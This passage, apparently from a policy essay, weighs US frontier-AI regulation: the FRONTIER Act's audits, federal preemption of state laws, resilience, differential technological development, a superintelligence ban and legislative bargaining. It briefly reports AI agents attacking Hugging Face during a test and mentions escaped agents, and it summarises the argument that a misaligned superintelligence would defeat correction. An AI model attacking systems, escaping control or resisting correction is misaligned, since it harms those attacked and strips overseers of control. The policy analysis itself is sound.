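Some policies belong in different groups depending on their details. An audit that runs alongside normal work puts little burden on a developer, but one that the developer has to pass before release is effectively a licence and can delay a useful model for months. The FRONTIER Act's audits are mostly of the first kind, because a company can release a model without waiting for the verifier's approval, although a bad report could lead to an emergency order.

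Preemption can fall into any of the four groups. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without adding any federal oversight, as Hung (2026) points out, so it would have helped deregulation at the expense of safety. A federal law stronger than the state laws it replaced could help both. A weak federal law that led to years of lawsuits over its meaning might help neither.

Faster permits for power plants are also hard to classify, since companies can use the electricity either to serve customers or to train stronger models. A government could reduce this conflict by requiring companies that benefit from the permits to meet security standards or reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research.

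Anyone can download, study and adapt open models, which helps small firms and independent safety researchers. But users can remove the safeguards, and developers can't recall the copies, so an emergency order against a model would do little once thousands of people had it. Limits are easier to justify for a specific dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen, than for open models in general.

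### The case for one national rulebook

The case for preemption is stronger for frontier models than for most uses of AI. A company trains one model for the whole country, so any state that regulates training effectively regulates it for everybody. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Obernolte and Trahan note in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks don't stop at state lines either.

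A national rule could also make better use of scarce experts. Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and a second state's audit of the same model would add much less safety than the first. Ten separate audits could even reduce safety if they took those experts away from research.

The economic claims are weaker. CCIA, Schruers's trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA assumes would come from faster AI adoption. The FRONTIER Act would leave in place most of the state rules that could slow adoption, so CCIA's figure can't be used to estimate that bill's savings.

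State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them. Few of those laws cover frontier safety. The California and New York statutes on frontier safety are very similar, so developers can mostly comply with both by following the stricter rule. The patchwork that businesses complain about consists mainly of rules on using AI, which this bill wouldn't replace.

### The case for state laws

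States passed AI laws when Congress didn't, and those laws supplied much of the FRONTIER Act's content. Letting several states try different rules can show which ones work, especially when nobody knows how long a safety audit should take or which incidents matter. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in objecting to the June draft in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

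People can support federal rules while rejecting preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because it blocked so many state laws.

State laws also serve as a backup if the federal government doesn't enforce its own. The FRONTIER Act partly preserves this backup by letting state attorneys general sue developers for violating its safety rules. But a state's lawsuit has to stop while the federal government pursues the same violation, and can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision. A lenient federal settlement might therefore prevent a state from seeking a larger penalty.

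Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests copying the strongest state provisions into federal law, according to Keith. This could settle much of the dispute between the two sides, but Congress would have to update the law regularly for it to keep working. Fiefia objected to the June draft's freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and that objection applies more strongly to the July bill's permanent block.

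### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" offers a different way to combine progress and safety. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. It also takes time to turn a better AI method into a useful product, and for that product to change how a hospital or a bank works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these delays to give society time to correct problems.

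They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor it and keep the authority to overrule it. Safety then depends at least as much on how organisations use AI as on how developers train it.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a strategy of resilience, meaning the ability to withstand failures that nobody predicted. In phishing, for example, a scammer's request for a persuasive business email can look the same as an honest one, so training a model to refuse harmful requests won't stop every scam. Email filters and secure logins can stop many scams, whoever wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licensing and limits on open models. They think those policies concentrate power, reduce competition and fail badly once somebody gets around them.

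The evidence from 2026 partly supports the case for resilience. Most businesses have been slow to adopt AI, and ordinary security measures would have prevented much of the damage from the break-ins. But slow adoption by hospitals doesn't protect against a system that its developer uses inside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had to decide whether to trust them. Resilience should be the default for AI that businesses and the public use, but it protects much less against a model that can do damage before its release.

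### Speeding up protection

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Its supporters can call on governments to speed up some technologies and slow down others.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in five years, a defence against it will arrive in eight, and each unprotected year carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. The total risk over the three-year gap is about 6%. Speeding up the defence by two years would cut that to 2%, as would delaying the technology by two years. Speeding up the defence doesn't delay the technology's benefits or require agreement with rivals.

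Governments could apply the principle by paying for better vaccines, sensors that detect new diseases in sewage, software with fewer flaws, and tools that show what an AI model is doing internally. They could also deregulate by creating a fast approval route for protective technologies, which would serve both aims provided regulators still checked that the products worked.

Differential development requires choosing which technologies to advance first, which is difficult. An AI tool that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them, so the result depends on who gets it first and how quickly people install updates. Research on making models more obedient may also make them easier to sell and so attract more investment in stronger ones. Nobody has a defence against a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and such a defence might never be found. Differential development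 is therefore most convincing as a response to misuse by people, and it may still require a slowdown if alignment research falls behind.

### The case for a ban on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that developers train AI systems without understanding the goals that result, and that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would defeat any attempt to correct it, so humanity wouldn't get a second try. If they are right, an audit can't make the system safe, because the auditors wouldn't know what to look for either.

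A ban could still leave people with much of what they want from AI. Businesses have only begun to use existing models, and developers could keep improving narrow tools for medicine or engineering. A limit on very large training runs may be easier to check than the quality of a safety plan, since a few factories make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But as algorithms improve, the limit would have to fall, and it would eventually cover computers that are much easier to hide.

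Many supporters of a ban on superintelligence want one that could end. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be safe and strong public support for building it. The ban in the Sanders bill is permanent, which makes it harder to defend. If alignment research succeeded, the main reason for the ban would be gone, but the law would still block the benefits of superintelligence while the risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war, kept accumulating.

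Its definition is also hard to apply. A model can beat most people at mathematics and still fail at an office task that a new employee learns in a week, so officials would have to decide which abilities count as matching human performance. If they waited until the answer was obvious, the ban might come too late.

A ban by one country could at best delay superintelligence unless other countries joined. Its supporters know this and mostly want a treaty. Even a treaty that some countries evade is a better choice than a well-audited race for someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but a person who puts the risk at 2% has far less drastic options to try first.

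### How bargaining makes the aims compete

Compatible policies can end up competing when legislators give up one to get another. Suppose safety supporters value an audit law at 3 points and dislike faster power permits by 1 point, while deregulators value the permits at 3 points and dislike the audit law by 1. Passing either law alone would leave one side worse off, but passing both would leave each side 2 points better off.

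The FRONTIER Act makes a less promising trade. It gives safety supporters audits and gives deregulators a block on state safety laws. Safety supporters may dislike the block as much as they value the audits, which would leave them with no net gain. The two sides could have agreed on permits instead. Trahan's switch to floor preemption makes the bill better for safety supporters but removes most of what deregulators were getting, which helps explain why she may have to continue without Obernolte.

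Preemption can also be bundled with unrelated causes. After failing twice to pass it, Republican leaders and the White House considered adding it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. A legislator could then have faced a single vote on both child safety and whether a developer should report an escaped agent.

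Some opposition has little to do with the cost of a particular rule. Fiefia's 2026 bill in Utah used the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act and would have made the biggest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate. Seven months later Trump signed an accord asking companies for internal controls and outside evaluation, so the administration evidently objected less to such precautions than to a state requiring them.

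An AI safety bill also has to compete with other priorities for hearings and staff. Incoming committee leaders in the House have lobbied against a single panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, Lau and colleagues report, and Democrats plan inquiries into Nvidia, data centres and surveillance.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that disclosure and outside auditing already had support from large developers and safety advocates. Legislators could pair those rules with relief from duplicate reporting or lighter paperwork for small businesses that use AI. Either would be easier to pass than faster permits for data centres, which voters had just rejected in most places that held ballots in November.
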